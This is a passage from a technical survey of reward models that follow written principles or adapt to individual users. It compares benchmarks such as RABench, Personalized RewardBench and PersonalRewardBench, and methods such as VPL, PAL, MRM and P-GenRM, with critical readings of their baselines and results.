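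Several language models answered each request to produce the training data. Four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the responses by how well they followed a principle. An algorithm looked for the longest ordering in which at least three judges supported each pairwise comparison, and dropped the responses that didn't fit. This produced about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

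RewardAnything began as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. During training, it wrote several evaluations of the same responses, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) made the evaluations closest to the judges' consensus more likely. The training penalized mistakes more heavily when the judges had seen a large difference in quality between responses.

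RABench uses the same method with the 50 unseen principles and with prompts from the original RewardBench. Two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 pairs.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy on RABench (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the best scalar model | 71.4 |
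| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |

RewardAnything gained more than 10 points from its training and nearly matched GPT-4.1. The method of training also mattered, since training Qwen3-8B to imitate the consensus evaluations directly lowered its accuracy to 62.3%.

The version without principles is a more suitable baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. It got about two thirds of the pairs right, so many RABench responses must be better or worse for reasons that don't depend on the principle. Adding the principles raised accuracy by 14.5 points.

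The labels may also favour some of the models. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four judges that helped produce them, and RewardAnything learned from the same four judges. The human checks reduce this problem but can't restore the responses that the algorithm dropped because the judges disagreed.

### Other models that take written criteria

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models that accept any rubric and give a score with an explanation. The models can rate one response from 1 to 5, choose between two, or give a yes-or-no verdict. The training data came from 45 existing datasets, most of which had no rubric, so the researchers added one using templates or a language model. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded examples in which its verdict didn't match the original label. The final training sets had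 only 4,000 or 14,000 examples.

At the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took principles from human feedback instead. They began with 40,821 pairs of responses on which people had written comments. A language model turned the comments into short principles, such as "code readability", and recorded whether the response met each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to say whether a response meets a given principle. The reward is:

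r(x, z, y) = ln P(Yes | x, z, y) − ln P(No | x, z, y)

The new model's developers built PrincipleBench, a benchmark of 487 response pairs, to test it. Three people judged each response on points such as accuracy, relevance and repetition, and the benchmark includes only labels on which all three agreed. The new model scored 91.6%, compared with 73.5% for RewardAnything and 67.2% for an R3 model with 14 billion parameters.

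These scores are limited evidence that the new model follows principles. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 89.5% without seeing the principles, about ten cases out of 487 behind the new model. The principles in PrincipleBench describe faults that almost nobody wants, so a model can usually pick the right response without knowing which fault matters. Accuracy and relevance were also among the most common themes in the new model's training, so the benchmark doesn't test unfamiliar principles.

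The comparison with RewardAnything isn't quite fair either. Generative models that compared two responses side by side had to choose correctly in both orders, while the new model scored each response separately. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Sensitivity to order probably explains part of its low score on PrincipleBench too.

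The strongest evidence that reward models can follow unfamiliar criteria is probably RM-Mistral-7B's score of 93.1% on RPR after training only on other datasets. A model that ignored the criteria would have scored about 50%. RewardAnything scored 81.9% on principles kept separate from those it was trained on, but the baseline on that test is much higher.

*AdaPRA* (2026) applies the same idea to longer tasks. It gives rubrics to a reward model that judges the work of data science agents, and the model can revise the rubrics as it goes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes other systems in which the reward model writes its own criteria. Users of these systems have no direct way to replace those criteria.

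### Was RMGAP the first of its kind?

Zhou and Li call RMGAP "the first benchmark specifically designed to systematically evaluate reward model generalization across diverse preferences". Their review of earlier benchmarks mentions neither RPR nor RABench. Two years earlier, RPR had tested whether models re-rank the same responses. Other researchers were using RPR by 2025, for example to study personalized preference learning in *MiCRo* (2025).

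The claim is therefore too broad, but unlike RPR, RMGAP puts the preference inside a realistic request, offers four responses instead of two, and uses paraphrases to measure consistency. Wang, Zeng and colleagues similarly call their model the first scalar reward model to accept principles from users, but the context-aware model of Pitis and colleagues was also scalar and accepted written criteria a year earlier.

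### When criteria conflict

Users often want several things at once. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a common way to combine them:

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here s is the response's score on criterion c_k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. The weights can decide which response wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one way in at most 12 words. If A's two strengths have weights of 0.35 each and B's two have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

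A rubric that lists these four criteria without weights doesn't determine which response is better when the criteria conflict, but judges often choose one anyway. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact result on each criterion and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. With reasoning off, the models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Models with reasoning on broke this rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

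However, a model can't determine by reasoning how a user weighs the criteria if the user never said. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged actual responses under a rubric with no rule for conflicts between criteria, in 29.8% of 400 cases it chose a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice. If a model uses the same unstated weights for everyone, it still applies a universal preference, even though the criteria are explicit.

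Yu and colleagues also found that RewardAnything's accuracy depends on how the principle ranks correctness against length. They tested it on the hard cases in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more polished style. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle said to judge only correctness and 81.6% when length could break ties, but much lower when the two had equal importance. They attribute the drop to confusion caused by unclear priorities. But RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better, so a model that followed the principle and gave length equal weight should score lower.

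### From written criteria to real users

RPR and RABench rely on language models for most of their labels. But in *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of responses to tasks involving images. They judged each pair on several criteria, one at a time, including factual accuracy, creativity and conciseness. In 315 of the 425 cases, different criteria favoured different responses.

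Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models and counted a case as correct only if the model matched the human verdict on every criterion. The best scores were 53.2% on reasoning tasks and 32.8% on open-ended ones. A judge that ignored the criteria could have scored at most 13.5% and 31.1%, by correctly judging every case in which the verdicts on different criteria didn't conflict. The best models clearly used the criteria on reasoning tasks, but the scores don't show that they did on open-ended ones. The researchers had removed cases that strong judges found easy, and newer models would probably do better.

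Real users also rarely write down their criteria. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4 Turbo guess the missing context. Without any context, the context-aware reward model agreed with 77.2% of the choices, and with the guessed context it agreed with 78.1%. When GPT-4 Turbo saw which response the person had chosen before writing the context, agreement rose to 90.9%. Some of that increase must come from the answer leaking into the context. Even so, the reward model could make good use of a suitable description, but finding one was difficult.

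Even when users state a criterion, they may disagree about which response meets it. Pan and colleagues studied this with MultiPref, a dataset in which people scored responses on separate criteria and also made an overall choice. The researchers named a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The winner contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when it was based on that person's own scores, and in 28.8% of the same cases when it was based on the average scores of other people.

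The first figure may be low partly because people adjust their scores to fit their overall choice, but the difference is large, and it stayed about as large when Pan and colleagues used one other person's scores instead of an average. A reward model could follow the instruction "prefer the clearer response" perfectly by most people's standards and still choose the wrong response for a user who finds a different one clearer.

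## Can a reward model work out what a particular user wants from a profile?

Users who never state a criterion may still leave evidence of what they want, such as their past questions. *Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, collects this evidence in profiles. It has 2,830 questions from real people, each with the person's earlier posts, a rubric specific to that person, and two responses, one written to meet the rubric and one written to avoid meeting it.

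### Where the rubrics come from

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) takes its questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The title of each post is the question, and the user's earlier posts form the profile. In the body of the post, the user describes their situation and what they hope to learn. A language model turned this description into a rubric of about five items. Annotators rated how well the rubrics matched the descriptions, giving an average of 4.9 out of 5.

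The rubrics therefore reflect what users wrote, but they may be impossible to predict in full. The tested models don't see the description of the current question that the rubrics are based on, and a user may need something this time that can't be inferred from their earlier posts.

For each question in Personalized RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B wrote two responses of up to 100 words each. Both prompts included the user's profile. The prompt for the chosen response presented the rubric as a list of things the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected response presented the same list as things the user didn't want.

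People then rated how well the responses met the rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen responses averaged 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12. Both kinds of response scored well on general quality (correctness, relevance and helpfulness), with a smaller gap between them. These ratings confirm that the pairs differ as intended, but they don't show which response the original user would have picked. As Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, outside annotators have no direct access to a user's preferences.

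### One question, from profile to score

One user asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" According to their profile, they have lost interest in their research, struggle with motivation, would like to bring in computing, and often turn to their supervisor for guidance.

The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a shift towards a newer discipline. The rejected response also recommends the newer discipline but treats the boredom as a problem for the student to solve alone.

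A judge gives the response a mark of 0 on each rubric item it doesn't cover, 1 on each it partly covers and 2 on each it covers very well. The response's score is its average mark divided by 2, so every item counts equally. The marks in this table are illustrative, but the five items are the real rubric.

| Rubric item | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the supervisor's guidance on motivation | 2 | 0 |
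| Comparison of the proposed methodologies | 1 | 1 |
| Communication with the supervisor | 2 | 0 |
| A middle ground or alternative approach | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on productivity and data collection | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.2** |

A reward model without the rubric would have to guess these items from the profile. The supervisor's guidance and the student's motivation are fairly easy to guess, but data collection is harder.

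The model hardly needs the profile here, though. The user asked whether to tell the supervisor, and the rejected response never answers, so most people would prefer the chosen response without knowing anything about the student. This example is the first in its domain, not one the designers selected for effect, and they acknowledge that its rubric overlaps with ordinary professional etiquette.

### What a score of 76% means

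The main accuracy results come from models that did not see the profile. The table gives some of these accuracies as percentages, with two reference points.

| Model | Type | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose judge | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | General-purpose judge | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
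| InternLM2-7B | Scalar | 66.1 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 66.7 | 67.2 | 72.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | Scalar | 48.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Function words only | Simple classifier | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the true rubric | General-purpose judge | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The highest score without the rubric, 75.94%, is therefore what a model can get knowing nothing about the user beyond the question. It reflects how much personal wishes overlap with general quality rather than how well a model adapts to a person. A model could improve on it by better judging what most people want. Each pair appears with only one user, so the benchmark never requires a model to reverse its ranking for a different user.

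Size didn't reliably help. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

Some of the overlap may be stylistic. The designers trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". It reached 65.0% on arts and entertainment, about the same as GPT-5.1. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on the benchmark's own pairs, but it shows that 50% is too low a baseline, since a model can beat it without using the content.

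The designers argue that reward models don't depend on such cues. When the designers paraphrased every response, the average accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that exact wording matters little. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing differ from the same models' main results by up to 6.6 points, and it is unclear why.

### From profile to predicted rubric

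Adding the profile to the reward model's prompt lowered accuracy on average. According to the designers, this happened because ordinary reward models learn from short prompts and responses and have never had to extract a preference from many old posts.

They then added a planner, a language model that reads the question and the profile and writes a predicted rubric, ẑ. The reward model scores each response with this rubric instead of the raw profile, as r(x, ẑ, y). They trained the planner on about 24,000 other LaMP-QA questions with known rubrics. Using the predicted rubrics made up for the accuracy lost with raw profiles and often raised accuracy above the level reached with no profile.

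Salemi and Zamani had introduced the planner to help language models write better answers, and their results show a similar pattern. The table gives the average rubric score of the answers, from 0 to 1. Models given a profile received only the posts from it that were most relevant to the question.

| Language model | No profile | Another user's profile | Own profile | Own profile and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
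| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The models did worse with another user's profile than with no profile, so the benefit comes from information about the right person and not just from a longer prompt. But the correct user's profile barely helped the two stronger models until the planner turned it into a rubric.

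The planner's predictions still had much room to improve, since Qwen 2.5 scored roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as high when Salemi and Zamani gave it the true rubric instead. (They describe these as gains of 155% to 208%, but gains that large would put the scores above the maximum of 1.) The training data may partly explain the gap. A smaller language model extracted the training rubrics, which have about three items each, while the test rubrics have about five, so the planner may learn to stop too early.

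Other researchers also generate a rubric before judging. In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) train a model to write a checklist for each user, and report higher accuracy, including on data unlike the training set. Qiu and colleagues look for lasting habits instead of the needs behind one question. Their system proposes rubric items from texts that a user wrote and, in its strictest setting, keeps an item only if every text in the sample satisfies it. This filter would remove an item like "effect on data collection", which matters for one question about one PhD, but it would also keep items that almost any competent text satisfies. Further training therefore rewards rubrics that score the user's own writing above language models' imitations of it.

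### Fine-tuned personalized models

Personalized RewardBench also trained reward models on choices from Chatbot Arena. One was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the others used GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe, four methods for learning a user's preferences. These methods normally rely on a record of a user's choices or on settings learned for each known user. Neither was available because each user in the benchmark has only one question, so the paper adapted the methods to use written information about the user, such as a short persona or recent posts.

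The table shows average accuracy over the three domains, in percent, for two sizes of Llama model.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |

If each domain is counted separately, the profile helped in 12 of 15 cases with the larger model but only 5 of 15 with the smaller one. Adding the profile raised PAL's score by more than five points at one size and lowered it by almost six at the other. The small Bradley-Terry model without the profile had the best average.

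These results provide little evidence about how well the original methods work with the data they were designed for. The comparison is also imperfect because the Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe models still received some context about the user in the "no profile" condition, where only the persona summary was missing.

### Writing the scoring rules before judging

*P-GenRM* combines the planner and the judge in one generative reward model. It reads three of the user's past choices, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It then describes the user's likely preferences for the current request, turns them into criteria with percentage weights, scores each response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and adds up the weighted scores.

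The criteria can change with the request. When one user asked for music recommendations, helpfulness counted for 30% and creativity and depth for 10%. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, creativity was no longer a criterion and philosophical engagement counted for 15%. In both cases, most of the weight went to helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, which nearly everyone wants.

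Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate evaluations by OpenAI's o3, which had seen both the users' past choices and their stated preferences. The developers kept only evaluations that passed a filter.
2. Reinforcement learning then trained it to work from past choices alone. It earned 1 point for scoring the preferred response higher, and up to 0.5 points for an evaluation that covered the preferences the user had stated or, where there were none, preferences that a language model had inferred.
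3. The last stage gradually added harder pairs and rewarded only the correct verdict.

The main test was PersonalRewardBench, a different benchmark despite the similar name. It contains real choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. All the models below are based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
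|---|---|---|
| Llama as a judge, no information about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama as a judge, with past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, no information about the user | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations plus 8 based on similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| P-GenRM, 8 evaluations based on similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

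The most useful baseline is the Bradley-Terry model, which learned from the same population but can't distinguish between individual users. P-GenRM beat it by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena results have standard errors of about 2 points, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

However, P-GenRM does use the user's own choices. Replacing them with those of eight similar users lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. Similar users' choices helped only when the model averaged scores based on them with several scores based on the user's own choices.

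The number of past choices also matters. On Chatbot Arena, versions of P-GenRM with one, two, three and four past choices scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%. With one or two, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model that ignores the user. The developers suggest that at least three choices are needed to see whether a preference is consistent. A fixed minimum of three seems doubtful, since the simulated users in Pitis and colleagues' experiment became steadily easier to predict as the number of choices rose from 2 to 32.

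*P-GenRM* also reports good generalization to new users on LaMP-QA, but the evidence is limited. The test compared rankings of only six language models in each of three subject areas. P-GenRM's average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, against 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With six models to rank, the smallest possible change in one area's correlation would produce that difference.

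### Inferring the preference or applying it?

On Personalized RewardBench, the main difficulty is inferring the user's preference. Gemini-3-Flash was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs when it had neither the rubric nor the profile, and on 1% to 2% when it had both. Less capable models can also apply the rubrics. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, scored the chosen response higher in 97.5% of pairs when it graded each response against the true rubric.

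The benchmark makes the rubric unusually easy to apply, though. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the chosen responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they share far more words with the rubric than the rejected responses do. A judge could get many pairs right by looking for the rubric's words.

Real choices are harder to predict even when people say what they want. In a preliminary experiment for *P-GenRM*, o3 judged a sample of response pairs from PRISM with different information about the user. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no user information, 64.2% with the user's own instructions for how an AI should respond, and 66.2% with those instructions, an inferred persona and the user's ratings of what mattered to them. The stated preferences may have been too general to settle a particular choice, o3 may have applied them badly, or the users may have chosen inconsistently, but the experiment can't distinguish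 between these explanations.

Recalling a preference also doesn't guarantee acting on it. A chatbot that can recall a user's pollen allergy may still plan a spring picnic without accounting for it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested chatbots and memory systems on 1,000 user preferences, both by asking about each preference directly and by setting a task in which it should matter. When users had stated their preferences explicitly, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two thirds.

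These systems wrote responses rather than judging them, but a reward model given a raw profile similarly has to identify which parts matter for the current question. The planner probably helped for the same reason that the models Pitis and colleagues tested did better with criteria than with scenarios. Working out what a person wants from a particular response is therefore harder than describing that person in general.

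Some of what a user wants isn't in the profile, and no planner can reliably infer it. A chatbot can ask the user instead. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can often uncover unstated preferences through conversation, although their success varied widely between tasks. Once the user has stated a preference, the reward model could judge responses by it.

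## How can a reward model learn a user's preference from past choices?

Asking users what they want takes effort, and many couldn't describe their tastes precisely. But a user who has picked the better of two responses a few times has already given some evidence of their preferences. The reward model has to use a short list of these choices, often between four and fifty, to score responses for that user.

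A separate reward model for each user would overfit the few choices available from that user. Researchers therefore train most of the model on everyone's choices and let only a small part vary by user, such as a few weights, a vector or a written description.

### A few weights for each user

In the simplest version, all users share K reward functions, φ_1 to φ_K, and each user u has a weight for each function:

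r_u(x, y) = w_u1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x, y)

Suppose φ_1 measures how brief a recipe is and φ_2 how fully it explains each step. The two lentil soup recipes might then score as follows:

| | Brevity | Explanation | Experienced cook (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Beginner (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Detailed recipe | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The features are the same for both users, but the users rank the recipes in opposite orders. If w is the weight on brevity and 1 − w is the weight on explanation, the short recipe scores higher by 2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3, so the order changes at w = 0.6.

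In practice, training finds the functions and the weights together by fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to choices grouped by user, so nobody has to name the functions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* calls the shared functions "reward features." Two other methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, use much the same formula, and PReF's developers call their method reward factorization. The factorization treats users' preferences as a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each entry is the strength of that user's preference. The formula approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones, one of user weights and one of features.

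Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, treat each user as a blend of K prototypes, or typical patterns of preference. One version of PAL has this score:

r_u(x, y) = f(y) · ( w_u1·g_1(x) + … + w_uK·g_K(x) )

Here f(y) is a vector describing the response y, and g_k(x) is the direction in which prototype k gives higher scores for the prompt x. Multiplying out gives the weighted sum above, with φ_k(x, y) = f(y)·g_k(x). In the other version, each user has an ideal point in a space of responses, and responses closer to that point score higher.

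PAL's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If every prototype scores response A above response B, every blend of them does too, so the weighted-sum version can't represent a user who prefers B.

For a new user, PAL fits only the K weights. Chen and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using two prototypes and ten choices from each new user. Accuracy was 91.6% for new users and 92.8% for users in the training data. A personalized version of DPO that learned separate settings for each training user scored 91.0% for those users but only 55.3% for new ones. The task was unusually easy, though, because the labels followed a rule about length. Most users preferred longer summaries and the rest preferred shorter ones, so two prototypes could describe everyone.

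### Learning where to start

With few choices, the weights a new user starts from matter a great deal. Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which put the detailed soup recipe ahead by 0.5 points. The user has made one choice, between two curry recipes, and picked the one that was a point higher on brevity and a point lower on explanation. A step of training on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights by:

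change in w = α · (1 − p) · (features of chosen − features of rejected)

Here α is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gave the user's choice. The starting weights give the two curry recipes the same score, so p is 0.5. With α = 0.4, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and the short soup recipe now leads by 0.5 points. One choice about curry flipped the ranking of the soups, but only because the starting weights were close to the point where that ranking changes.

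Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting weights for this purpose. Their method, meta reward modeling (MRM), repeats three steps:

1. It takes the shared starting weights and adjusts them with one training step on a tenth of a user's choices.
2. It tests the adjusted weights on the user's other choices.
3. It changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the adjusted weights would have done better, giving more importance to users whose choices remain hard to predict.

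A new user then needs only the first step. On PRISM, the dataset of choices from people in many countries, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% when Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights without this preparation.

### A hidden vector for each user

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use variational preference learning (VPL) to score responses for a new user without fitting anything to that user. A neural network called the encoder takes the user's past choices and outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ for each coordinate of a hidden vector z. The method draws z from this distribution. A second network, the decoder, takes z, a new prompt x and a response y, and outputs the score r(x, y, z).

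Training adjusts both networks to minimize:

loss = average of −ln sigmoid( r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z) ) + β · KL

The KL term measures how far the user's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which the model uses when it has no information about a user. For one coordinate, the term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Encoding information about the user therefore adds a small penalty, so the encoder should include it only if it improves the predictions.

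VPL gives a distribution for z, so it can also be used to choose which questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues picked the comparisons that would reveal most about z and needed about half as many as when they picked at random.

They tested the method on text with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. Their adaptation, UF-P-2, has two simulated users. One always prefers the response with the higher helpfulness score, and the other prefers the one with the higher honesty score. The researchers removed pairs on which the two agree, so a model that can't tell the users apart should be right about 50% of the time. UF-P-4 adds a user who cares about following instructions and one who cares about truthfulness, and it keeps pairs on which some users agree.

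With a small GPT-2 model, VPL scored 74.8% on UF-P-2, compared with 49.8% for ordinary training. VPL still beat ordinary training when 25% of the labels on the users' past choices were reversed, but only matched it at 50%, where the labels contain no information. VPL evidently used the labels in this experiment.

Later studies could not reproduce the advantage. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's encoder often gives every user the same distribution. This failure, known as posterior collapse, turns VPL back into a single reward model for everybody. They detected it by creating an opposite user for each real one, with every choice swapped. The opposite user's μ was roughly the negative of the original user's in a model that hadn't collapsed, but the same as the original user's in one that had.

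The KL penalty can't be the only cause of the collapse. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model on UF-P-2, the encoder collapsed at the lowest penalty weight β that Kim and Kim tried, but not at a β ten times higher. They suggest that collapse also happens because long, noisy texts are hard to compress into one vector, and because the decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone.

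Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds a penalty that is lowest when μ and the opposite user's μ point in opposite directions. It also allows distributions more complex than a normal distribution and lets the influence of z vary with how clear the user's preference is. SPL did not collapse in any of their tests. On UF-P-4, it scored 61.6% with the three-billion-parameter model, while VPL and ordinary training both scored about 57%.

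On UF-P-2 the gains were much smaller. The table compares accuracy in percent from three studies.

| Study and language model | Ordinary training | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 | not tested |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 49.9 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

Kim and Kim's VPL model had not collapsed in the run shown here, since its μ varied between users in 88% of the coordinates. It was still no more accurate than ordinary training. A vector that differs between users is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, because the differences may be unrelated to the users' preferences. The 62% accuracy of ordinary training suggests that Kim and Kim's version of the dataset was less evenly balanced, so accuracies can be safely compared only within a row.

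### Past choices in the input

A language model can also take the user's past choices directly as input. The simplest method, in-context learning, puts the user's earlier prompts and responses before the new prompt, with each earlier response marked "chosen" or "rejected". The model has to learn during training how to use these examples.

Other methods process the history first. Group preference optimization (GPO) converts each past choice from text into vectors and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next choice from them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model reason about why the user made each choice, write a short persona, and build a prompt for a judge from it. The paper also introduced PersonalRewardBench, the collection of real choices later used to test P-GenRM.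 PLUS trains a language model to summarize the user's history and gives the summary to the reward model.

Users can read and correct a written persona or summary, which they can't do with a vector. But the text can leave out details that matter for a later choice.

### Small gains with real people

Cai and colleagues compared most of these methods on choices by real people. They used 1,287 participants from PRISM, with about six conversations each, and 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Here the annotators used their own judgment, with no rule about length. Half the people were left out of the main training. The table gives accuracy in percent for these new users, after the model adapted to some of each user's choices.

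| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM with a newer Skywork model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

Apart from MRM, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on either dataset. PAL did worse than ordinary training, although it had scored over 90% when users differed only in the length they preferred. The fairest figures for MRM are probably those in the second-last row, which used the older Skywork model, as the ordinary model also appears to have done. In that row, MRM beat ordinary training by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

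Cai and colleagues also found that MRM's accuracy rose only slightly when they went from one shared reward function to two, and hardly at all with more. With a single function, a user's weight can scale the scores or, if it is negative, reverse their order, but it can't make one user favour brevity and another favour humour. Much of MRM's accuracy must therefore come from preferences that most users share.

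Some people were much harder to predict than others. MRM averaged 37.9% accuracy on the worst tenth of new PRISM users, which is below chance, and other methods did even worse. Bad luck probably explains part of MRM's low score, since each person had only about three conversations in the test.

Reward models may gain little from past choices on these datasets if people mostly agree or choose inconsistently. But the methods may also be failing to learn what the choices reveal. Researchers can check this with simulated users, whose preferences are known.

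### Swapping "chosen" and "rejected"

In September 2026, *Using Context Is Not Enough* tested whether reward models trained with in-context learning use the labels on past choices. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion, on the datasets UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. Each example included four past choices by a simulated user.

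Adding the history raised accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48.4% to 97.1% for Qwen and from 49.6% to 99.8% for Llama. If the models had learned which kind of response each user preferred, reversing the labels should have reversed their predictions.

To test whether reward models use the choices in a user's history, researchers measured the flip rate, the share of correct predictions that change when "chosen" and "rejected" are swapped in the history and the text stays the same. They kept only swaps that should have changed the prediction, but the average flip rate was just 14.05%.

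So the models used the text of the history but mostly ignored the labels. The researchers suggest that the models learned shortcuts, such as associating an answer with the questions the user had been asked. This is plausible because the past choices came from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million sets of four, while UF-P-2 has 7,516 training examples. Almost every example would have its own set, which the model could use to identify the example and memorize the right answer.

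A reward model that used each history only to identify a memorized training example would have high training accuracy and a low flip rate, but it would be useless for new examples. Test accuracy on UF-P-2 was consistent with this, at only 53.3% for Qwen and 51.9% for Llama. This explanation requires each example to keep the same history throughout training, so drawing a new set of past choices each time the model sees the example would be a good test.

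Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. In both training and testing, the researchers added an instruction that explained what "chosen" and "rejected" meant and told the model to reward responses like the chosen ones. With Qwen, the flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, where accuracy also dropped.

These are very small models, and larger ones may use the labels better. P-GenRM, which has 8 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning, became less accurate when other people's choices replaced the user's own. But that replacement changed the prompts and responses as well as the labels, so P-GenRM may still have relied on the same kind of shortcut. Running the label-reversal test on it would show more clearly whether it uses the labels.

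### Adding chosen responses and subtracting rejected ones

The paper's remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), uses the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a calculation that changes some of the model's weights for each user, so it doesn't rely on the model to interpret those words.

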